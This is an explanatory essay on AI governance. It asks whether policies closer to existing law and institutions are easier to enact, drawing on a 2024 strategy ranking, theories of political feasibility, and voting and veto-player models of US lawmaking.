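# How a policy's distance from existing law and institutions affects its chances of enactment in AI governance

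## What does it mean for a governance strategy to be feasible to enact?

AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Proposals vary widely in how much they would change. A modest one might require companies that already test their models to publish the results. An ambitious one might put the leading developers under government control, or stop every country from training models above some level of capability. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, draws a similar distinction between concrete proposals that would regulate AI through existing authorities, laws or institutions and those that would rely on new ones, such as licensing regimes, pauses on development or new international bodies.

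People often argue that governments will most readily enact proposals that extend existing law and institutions, because those proposals require the smallest change. A policy's distance from the status quo is how much it would alter existing legal powers, organisations and duties. The status quo is the law and practice that stay in place if nobody enacts anything. If they are right, advocates with limited time and money could start with the proposals closest to the status quo. Testing the argument empirically requires a fairly exact definition of "feasible".

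### Three strategies and a ranking

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), posted on two online forums that December, contains one of the most direct statements of the argument. It compares three plans for governing transformative AI, meaning systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Most of the analysis concerns which plan would be preferable depending on how soon such systems arrive and how hard alignment turns out to be, where alignment means making powerful AI reliably pursue the goals people intend for it. Only a few paragraphs discuss feasibility.

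Under Cooperative Development, many developers keep building AI while governments regulate and work with them. The more trustworthy developers use their lead to build protective technology, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. The strategy is based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, and its goal is to lengthen the time between when responsible developers get them and when irresponsible ones do. The programmer Vitalik Buterin favours a version with mostly private development of defensive tools and little central coordination, while other versions come close to "soft nationalisation", in which a few favoured companies cooperate closely with the state.

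Strategic Advantage rests on the belief that this kind of cooperation will fail, because rival states will not join in good faith or because the technology favours attackers too heavily. One state, or a small alliance led by the United States, would therefore nationalise its AI companies, formally or in effect, invest heavily in computing infrastructure, and try to develop aligned transformative AI before anyone else. SammyDMartin and colleagues name the writers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Samuel Hammond as its clearest proponents.

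A Global Moratorium would halt or slow AI development worldwide above a set level of capability. The usual mechanisms are limits on the computing power used to train a model and controls on the sale of advanced chips. Supporters include the campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. The report *A Narrow Path* proposes a moratorium of twenty years. The Existential Risk Observatory instead proposes a conditional treaty, under which a pause would begin only when AI systems cross specified danger thresholds.

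SammyDMartin and colleagues list three governance strategies in "approximately descending order of feasibility to enact": Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage, and Global Moratorium. They define this feasibility as "the feasibility of the AI governance community convincing the relevant actors" to enact policies that fit the strategy, and they leave aside whether the strategy would then succeed. This community is the researchers and advocates who work on AI policy. The relevant actors are mainly Western governments, sub-national governments such as California's, participants in international AI summits, and the leading AI companies.

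Cooperative Development comes first because parts of it were already in place in late 2024. The authors cite reporting requirements (legal duties to give the government or the public information about models, risks or incidents), the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), and the international summits. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models and that won strong support before its defeat. They infer that the plan "requires the smallest change". Governments would expand and add to existing legal structures, institutes and voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies that no law directly enforces. The only new element would be the deliberate deployment of protective technologies, and the authors concede that the partnerships to develop these did not yet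 exist.

They found less existing groundwork for Strategic Advantage. The United States was investing in domestic chip production, expanding defence AI projects and scrutinising AI companies more closely on national security grounds. Congressional committees had suggested building the capacity to develop artificial general intelligence, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had argued for similar policies. Nobody had adopted the central measures, nationalisation and state-led development. But states have run arms races before, and the authors expect that an intensifying AI race could lead to those measures.

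They rank Global Moratorium last because proposals for one had drawn attention but made little headway in any legislature. The points they list in its favour are growing public support for restrictions, calls from leading researchers, and precedents for international restraint. They judge that such restraint has worked partially for nuclear and chemical weapons, better for biological weapons, and better still for human cloning and space-based weapons. They add that these comparisons are mostly theoretical and that AI differs from those technologies in important ways.

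The ranking is a judgement. The analysis gives no probabilities and describes no method for reaching it, though it does report that the three strategies came from a literature review and conversations with experts. Some of the evidence also supports more than one strategy. The analysis cites SB 1047 as a sign of support for Cooperative Development and, a few lines later, as a bill with features of a moratorium, because it could have stopped the release of models whose developers could not show them to be safe. It also reports moratorium advocates' argument that controls on computing hardware would build on existing export controls and need fewer new governance inventions than the alternatives, which is very similar to the argument for Cooperative Development. If they are right, the instruments of a moratorium are closer to existing law than its last place suggests, though this leaves open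 the question of what states would have to give up.

Another difficulty is that each strategy combines several policies. The reporting rules and safety institutes of 2024 show that governments would adopt some parts of Cooperative Development, whose first steps are close to the status quo. Its authors say the plan may later need strict regulation if alignment proves hard. That regulation could be much further from the status quo, so the 2024 measures are weaker evidence that governments would adopt it.

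### Impossible and merely unlikely

Ranking proposals by feasibility assumes that feasibility comes in degrees, but in political argument, opponents often call a proposal infeasible to rule it out entirely. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) separates these uses into a comparative test and a categorical one, and *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) gives both in full. On the categorical test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if doing so breaches no hard constraint. Hard constraints hold always and everywhere, and the clearest cases are logic and the laws of physics. On the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tries is more likely to bring it about, given soft constraints, which vary with circumstances and which people can sometimes change.

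Lawford-Smith then worked out the difference in probabilities. Here O is an outcome, A is an action open to some person or organised group, and P(O | A) is the chance of O if they take A.

- Binary feasibility: O is feasible if and only if there is some action A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- Scalar feasibility: the feasibility of O equals P(O | A*), where A* is whichever available action gives O its best chance.

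Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best campaign anyone could run would give a federal reporting requirement a 30 per cent chance of enactment and a moratorium treaty a 1 per cent chance. Both pass the binary test because their chances are above zero, so only the scalar measure shows that the reporting requirement is more feasible.

SammyDMartin and colleagues decline to call any of the three strategies fundamentally infeasible. They assume that good-faith engagement with China is possible, that states can coordinate to slow development, particularly after a clear warning, that regulators can write rules that really do mandate safety testing, and that state-run projects will not inevitably fall into the hands of bad actors. Each assumption is disputable, but if they all hold, all three plans are possible and can be ranked only by likelihood. Lawford-Smith argues more generally in *Understanding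 Political Feasibility* that a binary test lenient enough to keep good but difficult options will rule out almost nothing, so practical politics needs degrees of feasibility.

Any such ranking depends mostly on soft constraints. Lawford-Smith lists economic, institutional and cultural ones, and observes that outcomes that clash with entrenched political institutions are less likely to succeed. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, illustrates the idea with American healthcare. Other rich countries run cheaper and better systems, so a lack of resources does not rule out reform in the United States. The obstacles are political culture and vested interests, which persuasion or bargaining could in principle overcome. A licence for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, is in much the same position, since no law of nature prevents Congress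 from requiring one.

Lawford-Smith's remark about entrenched institutions comes close to the claim about distance, but a policy's distance from an institution is different from its conflict with that institution. A government that sets up a small testing institute where none existed adds an organisation but may meet no opposition. Raising the fines in an existing statute a hundredfold changes no powers and creates no new body, but the government can expect strong opposition.

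Probabilities also depend on who is acting. Lawford-Smith argues that an agent's own reluctance never counts against feasibility, since people do not escape an obligation by declining to try. Other people's reluctance does count, as part of the circumstances in which the agent acts. Silva applies this to lawmaking, where a senator can make a bill more likely to pass just by voting for it, while a group of volunteers first has to persuade voters and politicians. Asking about feasibility "for the AI governance community" therefore means fully counting the unwillingness of legislators and executives. The same licensing law might be highly feasible for Congress but barely feasible for the people lobbying Congress.

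Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, reaches a related conclusion by asking what people use feasibility judgements for. One use is to assign blame, and there it makes sense to ignore a person's mere lack of will. Another is prediction. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and know that appealing to human dignity will persuade too few voters, while appealing to the cost of executions will persuade more. They would be irresponsible to plan as though voters had better motives. On this view, prediction requires actual probabilities, including the probability that anyone tries.

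That last condition matters in AI policy because some measures that fit Strategic Advantage, such as subsidies for chip factories, have powerful backers outside the AI governance community and may pass whether or not that community asks for them. They are likely to become law, but their passage is weak evidence of what the community could persuade anyone to do. Feasibility to enact is best understood as the chance that the actors whose consent a policy needs can be persuaded to adopt it, no matter who persuades them. This is a little broader than SammyDMartin and colleagues' definition, and easier to compare with the record of bills and orders.

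Carey also identifies a comparative use of "feasible", in which the word means that a proposal sufficiently resembles something that succeeded elsewhere. The 2024 ranking combines this use with a predictive one. Its case for Cooperative Development relies on what governments were doing about AI at the time, while its case for the moratorium relies largely on what they had once done about other technologies. The two kinds of evidence may well support the ranking's order, but there is no common scale for comparing them.

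The philosopher David Wiens objects to the distinction between hard and soft constraints because money, institutional capacity and motivation are finite too. Silva replies that some limits on these resources are hard and others soft, and that what matters is how much a particular agent has. The objection still has force for a small advocacy community. Several actions may each be feasible alone but not together, because one uses up what another needs. Hamlin calls this a question of "co-feasibility". A strategy made up of easy policies can therefore be difficult, since staff who spend a year on a reporting bill cannot also spend it on a treaty.

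### What enactment leaves open

A government can adopt a policy that nobody has the means to carry out. If the United States and China signed a treaty capping the computing power of any training run, they would have enacted it, but it would restrain no one unless inspectors could detect a forbidden run. SammyDMartin and colleagues treat verification as essential to a moratorium and note that it is hard to design so that it gives no country a strategic edge. Whether such verification is possible is a question of technical feasibility, which is often easier to state than political feasibility. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, remarked that analysts can explain technical or economic feasibility by pointing to the constraints involved, but use "political feasibility" much less precisely.

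Durability, or whether a policy survives changes of government and of company policy, is also a separate question. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required disclosures about large AI models and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety-testing standards. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2024* (2025) partly attributes the United States' lower score than the European Union on transparency and accountability to the revocation. By the time of its *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), most Biden-era safety rules had gone and individual states had become the main regulators. Lawford-Smith would count stability as part of feasibility, because a political recommendation always implies some length of time. That argument has considerable merit, but measures that are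 quick to adopt and quick to lose are common enough in AI policy that a single score would hide the trade-off between speed of adoption and durability.

Enactment also doesn't show that a policy is effective. Sceptics of Cooperative Development fear that its rules would slow down careful, law-abiding developers while doing little about catastrophic risk. A reporting requirement could pass and last for decades while collecting information about the wrong dangers. People still disagree about whether the strategy that is easiest to enact is too weak for the problem.

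The remaining question is whether a strategy is desirable. A state-led AI project, for example, might win approval and even produce the intended lead, but people could still reject it because it concentrates power, creates a single point of failure and raises the risk of war with the states that fall behind. Carey says a high chance of success adds weight to whatever value a proposal already has, but is not itself a reason to pursue it. Lawford-Smith likewise treats feasibility as one consideration among several, so an unlikely outcome may deserve effort if it would be very good.

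### How the United States makes binding rules

Much of the evidence about enactment comes from the United States, where the legal instrument determines who can enact or block a policy. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Silva describes the ordinary route for a federal statute, in which majorities in the House of Representatives and the Senate approve the same text and the president signs it. Most bills must also overcome the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it; certain budget bills are exempt. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on power already granted by the Constitution or a statute, and a later president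 can revoke it with a signature. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a federal agency issues under authority from a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Repealing a rule usually requires the same procedure. States pass their own statutes, which governors can veto, as California's did with SB 1047. Congress can also undo a state law through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, either by saying so expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with the state's.

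How feasible a policy is to enact depends on the legal route used as well as the policy's content. A duty to report safety tests could come from a presidential order, an agency rule, a federal statute or a state statute, and each route requires different people to agree. Any comparison of proposals by their distance from existing law and institutions therefore has to hold the route constant, or at least keep track of it.

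### The claim in a form that could be false

The 2024 ranking rests on the argument that, other things equal, governments are more likely to enact a policy the closer it is to existing structures. But a proposal that extends current law may also cost industry less, have better-connected sponsors or attract less attention, and one of these, rather than its closeness to existing structures, may explain its success.

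The claim also needs a measure of distance that does not depend on the outcome. SammyDMartin and colleagues cite the adoption of certain policies as evidence that Cooperative Development is close to the existing approach, and then cite that closeness as the reason it is feasible. This reasoning can never be proved wrong, because any policy that governments adopt then counts as close. A fair test would score each proposal against the law in force when it was introduced, before its outcome was known. The claim predicts a tendency, so one distant proposal that passes or one close proposal that fails would not refute it. The claim would be doubtful if, among proposals with similar costs, sponsors and routes to enactment, those that extended existing law failed about as often as those that broke with it.

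## Why would nearness to existing law make a policy easier to enact?

Political scientists developed theories of why policy changes slowly long before anyone proposed rules for AI. Some of these theories concern what officials can know about a reform, while others concern what people stand to lose when familiar arrangements change, or how many people must consent. They support to different degrees the claim that policies closer to existing law are easier to enact. The simplest voting model even implies that a large change can pass where a smaller one would fail.

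### Predicting the effects of small steps

The classic account is *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959), which describes a hypothetical official responsible for inflation policy. A fully rational official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and compare all possible policies, from central control of the economy to a completely free market. Lindblom thought no one could do this. Real officials pick one main goal, perhaps stable prices, and compare a few options they know from past disputes. They predict each option's results from the record of earlier small changes and expect to return to the problem later.

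In another part of the essay, which a blog reprinted as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012), Lindblom argued that this habit suits democratic politics. The two main American parties agreed on fundamentals and competed over details, such as the level of unemployment compensation. An official who studied options far outside that range would be studying policies that no majority would adopt. Small steps also make better use of limited knowledge, because a policy that resembles current practice has a track record. They also make it easier for each interest group to anticipate what the others will do next and repair any damage afterwards, which presumably gives it less reason to fight the first move.

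Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concludes that the evidence for Lindblom's basic premises, that people have limited capacity for analysis and that conflicting preferences affect policy, has grown stronger since 1959. Lindblom's approach has almost disappeared as a complete method for making decisions, although many of its individual techniques are thriving. The unqualified claim that large changes are politically impossible is harder to defend, because Congress passed Obamacare. The columnist Robert J. Samuelson, in *Budget deal ignores real issue*, cites that law as proof that transformational policies have unpredictable consequences, which may be right but is a separate matter from whether they can be enacted.

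The argument about knowledge is weaker when applied to AI rules. Officials can predict the effect of a slightly higher unemployment benefit because they have decades of data on benefits. They have only a few years of experience with rules for advanced AI models, so they have little evidence about what even a modest extension of those rules would do. They would have a much longer track record to draw on if they extended product liability or export control law instead.

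Lindblom thought that small steps could add up to large change. The American parties, for example, came to accept government responsibility for the unemployed gradually, from the early 1930s to the Employment Act of 1946. In a 1979 sequel, Lindblom argued that a rapid series of small changes could transform a policy sooner than an occasional large reform. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, which reviews six decades of health policy in four countries, similarly distinguishes the size of a change from its speed. Its four patterns of change include a single "big bang" and a "mosaic" of many small changes made at once. A strategy for governing AI could likewise end up far from current law through a series of bills, each close to the law at the time.

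### The costs of leaving an established path

In Lindblom's account, officials prefer small steps because they can predict the results. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, examines how people begin to arrange their affairs around a rule after it takes effect. He reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely.

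A standard illustration starts with an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds. After thousands of draws, the proportion of red barely changes. That proportion could have settled almost anywhere, and it depends largely on the first few draws.

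Pierson applies the economist W. Brian Arthur's work on technology to political institutions. New organisations are expensive to set up. People who work with an institution learn how to use it, other organisations adapt to it, and everyone tries to back the arrangement they expect to last. A company that has trained its staff on one safety-testing standard will usually find a revised version cheaper to adopt than a replacement. The longer the standard has been in use, the more the company and its suppliers have invested in it.

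Elections strengthen the effect. Voters feel the drawbacks of a policy change right away, while many of the benefits arrive when someone else is in office. In 1981 an adviser asked President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security. Stockman reportedly saw no point in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians also deliberately make rules hard to reverse, since they know their opponents may soon hold office.

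For these reasons, breaking with existing institutions is harder than extending them. But Pierson's evidence is mostly about whether institutions survive. One study he cites, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, identified 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that share for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years. Figures like these show that large organisations tend to last, but they are weaker evidence about which new bills a legislature will pass.

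Path dependence also takes time to build, so a policy's distance from a young institution should matter less than its distance from an old one. Many people have organised their careers or businesses around patent law, federal procurement or the division of powers between Washington and the states, but few have yet done so around an AI safety institute. An AI policy that disturbed any of those older arrangements would therefore meet more entrenched resistance than one that disturbed a safety institute.

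Governments can sometimes move everyone to a new system at once. Pierson's example is Britain's shift to metric units, which the market would have struggled to bring about because nobody gains much by switching alone. The main obstacle in that case was coordination, and switching costs were fairly low. Pierson doubts that governments will often manage such a shift when those costs are high.

### One voter and one proposal

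*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) offers a model of how large a change can be before it fails, which neither Lindblom nor Pierson specifies. The model describes local referendums on public spending, such as school budgets. An agenda setter, perhaps the school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level already set by law. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget possible. Because voters compare the proposal with the fallback and not with their ideal budget, a low fallback lets the setter win approval for a high budget.

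The same reasoning applies to a legislature. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the law regulates AI developers. The pivotal voter is the legislator whose vote decides whether a bill reaches the majority it needs. Call this voter's ideal level of strictness *v*, the status quo *q*, and the proposal *x*. If the voter dislikes rules that are too strict exactly as much as rules that are too lax, the voter accepts *x* whenever it is at least as close to *v* as *q* is:

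|*x* − *v*| ≤ |*q* − *v*|

When the status quo, *q*, is laxer than the voter's ideal policy, *v*, the voter accepts any policy from *q* up to 2*v* − *q*.

| Status quo (*q*) | Pivotal voter's ideal (*v*) | Strictest rule the voter accepts | Largest increase that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If current law is at 2 and the pivotal voter's ideal is 4, the law is two units too lax, so the voter will accept a law up to two units too strict, or 6. If current law is at 3.5, it is only half a unit too lax, and the voter will accept nothing above 4.5. If the law is at 2 but the voter's ideal is 6, even the strictest rule on the scale can pass. If the law already matches the voter's ideal, nothing stricter can pass.

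A bill that would set strictness at 5.5 passes if the status quo is 2, a change of 3.5 units, but fails if the status quo is 3.5, a change of only 2 units. Whether a bill can pass therefore depends on how far the status quo is from the pivotal voter, and not only on the size of the change.

Advocates who begin with easy measures can therefore make stronger ones harder to pass. If they raise the law from 2 to 3.5, they satisfy most of the pivotal voter's demand for regulation, and the limit on the next bill drops from 6 to 4.5. Had they waited, they might have won a 6. Pierson's argument supports starting with easy measures, because a first law creates staff, expertise and beneficiaries that may in time change what the pivotal voter wants. Which effect is larger probably varies from case to case, and the voting model alone can't show which, because it treats the voter's ideal as fixed.

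The fallback may be a level of policy that nobody chose recently. Oregon school districts could raise a certain amount without asking voters. Simplifying a little, Romer and Rosenthal describe this amount as a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, with 6 per cent growth for every year since. Two districts with similar needs could therefore face quite different fallbacks because their budgets had differed in 1916. AI law can drift in a similar way. If models become more capable while the statute stays the same, the statute leaves more dangerous activity unregulated, and a legislator may come to see it as too lax even though their view of the right level of strictness hasn't changed.

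The numbers depend on strong assumptions. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Predicting an outcome requires knowing who controls the agenda, what that person and the voters want, and how much everyone knows. If the pivotal voter in the first row disliked each unit of excess strictness twice as much as each unit of laxity, the limit would be 5 instead of 6. A committee chair who wanted a strictness of 3 would offer a bill at 3, and the small change would reflect the chair's preference rather than a limit on what could have passed.

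The model's scale also measures what the voter cares about rather than legal distance, so creating a new agency with almost no powers may count as very little change.

### When several people must agree

Most laws need more than one person's consent. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term veto player for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. In the United States the basic veto players are the House, the Senate and the president. The "winset" of the status quo is the set of policies that every veto player would agree to put in its place.

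On the same scale, with the status quo at 2, suppose a bill needs the consent of one player whose ideal is 4 and another whose ideal is 6. The first accepts anything from 2 to 6 and the second anything from 2 to 10, so the winset runs from 2 to 6. A third veto player with an ideal of 3 would accept nothing above 4, which would cut the winset in half. A third player with an ideal of 5 would make no difference, because any bill that satisfies the player at 4 also satisfies the one at 5. Counting the people who must sign can therefore mislead, because the effect of adding a player depends on that player's ideal.

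Tsebelis proves that the winset never grows when a veto player is added or when two players move further apart along the same line. Disagreement within a collective body has the opposite effect, because a divided legislature can form many different majorities, and one of them may accept a change that a united legislature would refuse. When the winset is small, only incremental changes can pass. This result is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that nearness to existing law makes a policy easier to enact. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) applies it to President Clinton's health plan, which failed in Congress although smaller health measures passed later.

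Yet a small winset can also block small changes. Passing a law takes time, staff and favours, and Tsebelis notes that players will not bother if the new policy would be only slightly better than the old one. Suppose the pivotal voter thinks passing any law is worth the effort only if it brings strictness at least one unit closer to their ideal. If the status quo is 3.5 and the ideal is 4, the best possible bill gains only half a unit, so the voter keeps the existing law.

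Distance should also matter more in some countries than in others. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) classes the United States and Italy as having many veto players, and the United Kingdom and Greece as having one. A British government with a solid majority can pass a law that would have no chance in the United States. Changing the decision rule has a similar effect. Until 1987 the governments of the European Community mostly decided by unanimity, which made each a veto player. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years.

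Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) adapts the one-dimensional model to American procedure. The filibuster makes the senator who supplies the sixtieth vote pivotal on most bills, rather than the middle senator. If the president opposes a bill, it needs the vote of the legislator who completes the two-thirds majority required to override a veto. Suppose the president prefers lax rules. The legislator whose vote would override a veto has an ideal of 3, the middle legislator 5, and the senator who can sustain a filibuster against looser rules 6.

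If the status quo is 4, the middle legislator wants to move it to 5, but the legislator at 3 prefers 4, so the president's veto stands. If the status quo is 5.5, the middle legislator wants to lower it by half a unit, but the senator at 6 blocks the change. Krehbiel calls the range between the outer pivots, here from 3 to 6, the gridlock interval, because no status quo inside it can move. But if the status quo is 1, the legislator at 3 accepts anything up to 5, so the law can move four units even though the half-unit change failed.

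The filibuster may also explain the political scientist David Mayhew's surprising 1991 finding that Congress passes about as many important laws when different parties control it and the presidency as when one party controls both. Tsebelis argues that important bills nearly always need some votes from the minority party in the Senate, even when one party nominally controls both branches. If so, winning an election will help an ambitious AI bill less than its sponsors might hope.

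### Why policy sometimes jumps

Theories of gradual change don't easily explain why policy sometimes moves a long way in a short time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed an explanation, which they called punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most of them to small communities of specialists, agencies and interest groups. These communities share an understanding of their subject and change policy slowly. Sometimes outsiders change how people see the subject, or take it to a court, committee or state government where the specialists have less influence. More people then pay attention, which draws in still others, and policy can shift abruptly. In the 1950s, for example, most Americans associated nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity. As safety became the dominant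 concern, opponents found new places to challenge nuclear power, and the specialists lost control of the policy.

Budget data fit the pattern. Weible, in *Policy Dynamics*, plots annual changes in United States federal spending from 1800 to 2004 and finds that most are close to zero. If spending changed only through many small, independent adjustments, the changes would follow a bell curve, with very few extreme values. Jones, Baumgartner and others have found far more extreme changes than a bell curve would contain, and fewer moderate ones, in the United States and elsewhere. But these data measure changes in spending rather than in law, and a government can double a programme's budget without altering any legal power.

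John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is more specific about timing. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s and concluded that attention to problems, specialists' work on proposals, and changes in the political mood and the people in office develop largely independently. When a pressing problem, a finished proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, a policy window opens, usually briefly. A disaster or an election can open one, and a serious AI incident might too. Advocates with a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem under discussion. Kingdon thought gradual change was a fairly good description of how specialists develop proposals, but not of how subjects reach the top of the agenda.

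Both theories are compatible with the voting model. A crisis that moves the pivotal voter's ideal from 4 to 6 raises the limit from 6 to 10, even though the law has not changed. Long neglect has a similar effect because the status quo can fall further behind what the pivotal voter wants, which makes the eventual correction large.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner and four colleagues, tested how often policy changes in ordinary circumstances. They picked lobbyists at random from the reports lobbyists file with Congress and asked them which issues they were working on. This gave them 98 issues, many of which the public had never heard of. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues for four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60 per cent of the issues, but where it did, the change was usually substantial. Differences in money and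 other resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

These results suggest that policy usually stays the same and sometimes changes a lot, rather than adjusting steadily in small steps. They do not show that large proposals pass more easily than small ones, because the number of each enacted also depends on how many were proposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lobbyists pursue 80 large changes and 20 small ones, and that a quarter of the large ones and half of the small ones succeed. Congress then enacts 20 large changes and 10 small ones. Two thirds of the enacted changes are large, even though a small proposal was twice as likely to pass. Testing whether nearness to existing law makes enactment easier therefore requires counting the failed proposals of each size as well.

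### A new institution or an old one

The argument for nearness usually assumes that extending an existing institution is easier than creating a new one. Pierson gives reasons both for and against this assumption. A new body needs staff, offices, procedures and a reputation, which an existing agency already has. But an existing agency also has rules that its founders made hard to change, and people who depend on the way it works now. Anyone who wants to reform it must deal with the committees that oversee it, the industries it regulates and often its own employees. Few of them are formal veto players, but some can persuade a veto player to object.

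A new institution can avoid many of these conflicts if it leaves everyone else's powers alone. Suppose Congress wants the government to test frontier models before release. If it gave the task to an agency that already regulates consumer products, that agency's current clients might worry that testing would take up its budget and attention, and several committees might dispute who should supervise the new work. A small separate office would threaten fewer people. It could well be easier to enact, even though it would be the larger change on a measure of distance that counts new organisations.

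Governments use both methods. Weible reports that Colorado adopted 55 policies on oil and gas development between 2007 and 2019, some of which added a layer to existing rules while others removed or modified them. We cannot tell from the count which kind was harder to pass. The advantage of a new body also depends on what it does. A licensing agency that took over decisions from existing regulators would provoke the same conflicts as reforming those regulators, and would also have start-up costs. A small office that threatens nobody may have few defenders when a later government wants to close it.

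### When greater distance should lower the chance of enactment

In the voting model so far, every bill inside the limit passes and every bill beyond it fails. Real advocates do not know exactly where the limit is, and with this uncertainty added, the model comes close to supporting the ordinary claim that smaller changes are easier. Suppose the status quo is 2 and an advocate knows only that the pivotal voter's ideal lies somewhere between 2 and 6, with every point equally likely. A bill at *x* passes if the ideal is at least (*x* + 2)/2. The chance of passing is therefore 87.5 per cent for a bill at 3, 62.5 per cent for a bill at 5, and 25 per cent for a bill at 8. Each extra unit of distance lowers the odds as long as the bills share a starting point, a direction and a pivotal voter.

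If a crisis then moves the range of possible ideals to between 4 and 8, the bill at 8 has a 75 per cent chance. It is twice as far from the status quo as the bill at 5, yet its chance is now higher than that bill's was before the crisis. Comparisons between bills from different years, countries or areas of law can therefore easily mislead.

Distance from existing law should hurt a policy's chances most where the law is already close to what the pivotal voter wants, or where it lies between veto players who want to move it in opposite directions. In the second case, even a small change may fail. Distance should also hurt more when the existing arrangement is old and many people have invested in it, and when a proposal goes so far beyond past practice that legislators can't tell what it would do. These predictions assume that the subject is getting no more attention than usual and that the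 nearer option disturbs fewer people. The second assumption is often false when the choice is between reforming a well-defended agency and setting up a small new one.

The claim that nearness to existing law makes a policy easier to enact should be least reliable soon after a shock, in a country with few veto players, and on a subject where the law has fallen far behind what the pivotal voter wants. Under those conditions, a modest bill may be no more likely to pass than an ambitious one, and it may use up the political demand that could have passed a larger one.

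## How can a proposal's distance from existing structures be measured?

Voting models place every AI law on a single scale of strictness, but real proposals change several things at once. A bill that asks companies only for test results they already publish may still need 60 votes in the Senate. An emergency order may need no votes at all and yet force a company to withdraw its main product. Splitting distance into five questions makes such proposals easier to compare:

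- Does anyone already have the legal authority to impose the measure?
- Can an existing body do the work?
- How far does the duty go beyond what companies already do?
- How many veto players have to consent?
- Do other countries have to join?

A proposal can be close to the status quo on one question, such as whether the government has the legal authority to act, and distant on another, such as whether it has the staff. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It also authorised departments to train a reserve of outside executives for emergencies, but no such units were active, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI.

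Measuring a duty against current practice requires choosing a company for the comparison. A requirement to hire outside testers changes little for a developer that already hires them but a lot for one that does all its testing in-house.

The question about other countries concerns only enactment. The United States could require licenses for training runs without other countries, even if some developers then moved abroad, making the policy less effective. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the country could act on most issues raised by current or near-term AI systems through its own state and federal institutions if it had the political will.

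### From a voluntary promise to a treaty

Legal authority is the easiest part of distance to arrange in steps. A voluntary promise needs no legal authority, because a company can commit to whatever it likes and later change its mind. Governments can still encourage such promises. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 invited developers to let federal officials review certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. The Defense Production Act also let the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that developers could use such agreements to share safety information, or even to set a common pace for larger training runs.

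The next step is an order under existing powers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on their most capable models, and the Commerce Department was collecting reports by January 2024. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to obtain a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, officials have used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China.

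An agency rule rests on the same kind of statute, but it applies to a whole class of companies and usually takes longer to write. For example, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export control list. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

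If no existing statute fully covers a problem, legislators can amend one. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) give the example of California's Assembly Bill 1008, which clarified that the state's privacy law covers personal information in the output of AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act similarly extended artists' rights over their public image to AI-generated voices. Curl and Rozenshtein think privacy may be more tractable than other AI problems because states have spent years developing legal frameworks they can adapt. But they add that privacy is also unusually hard to regulate because many of AI's benefits depend on processing sensitive data, so having a statute to amend removes only one of the obstacles.

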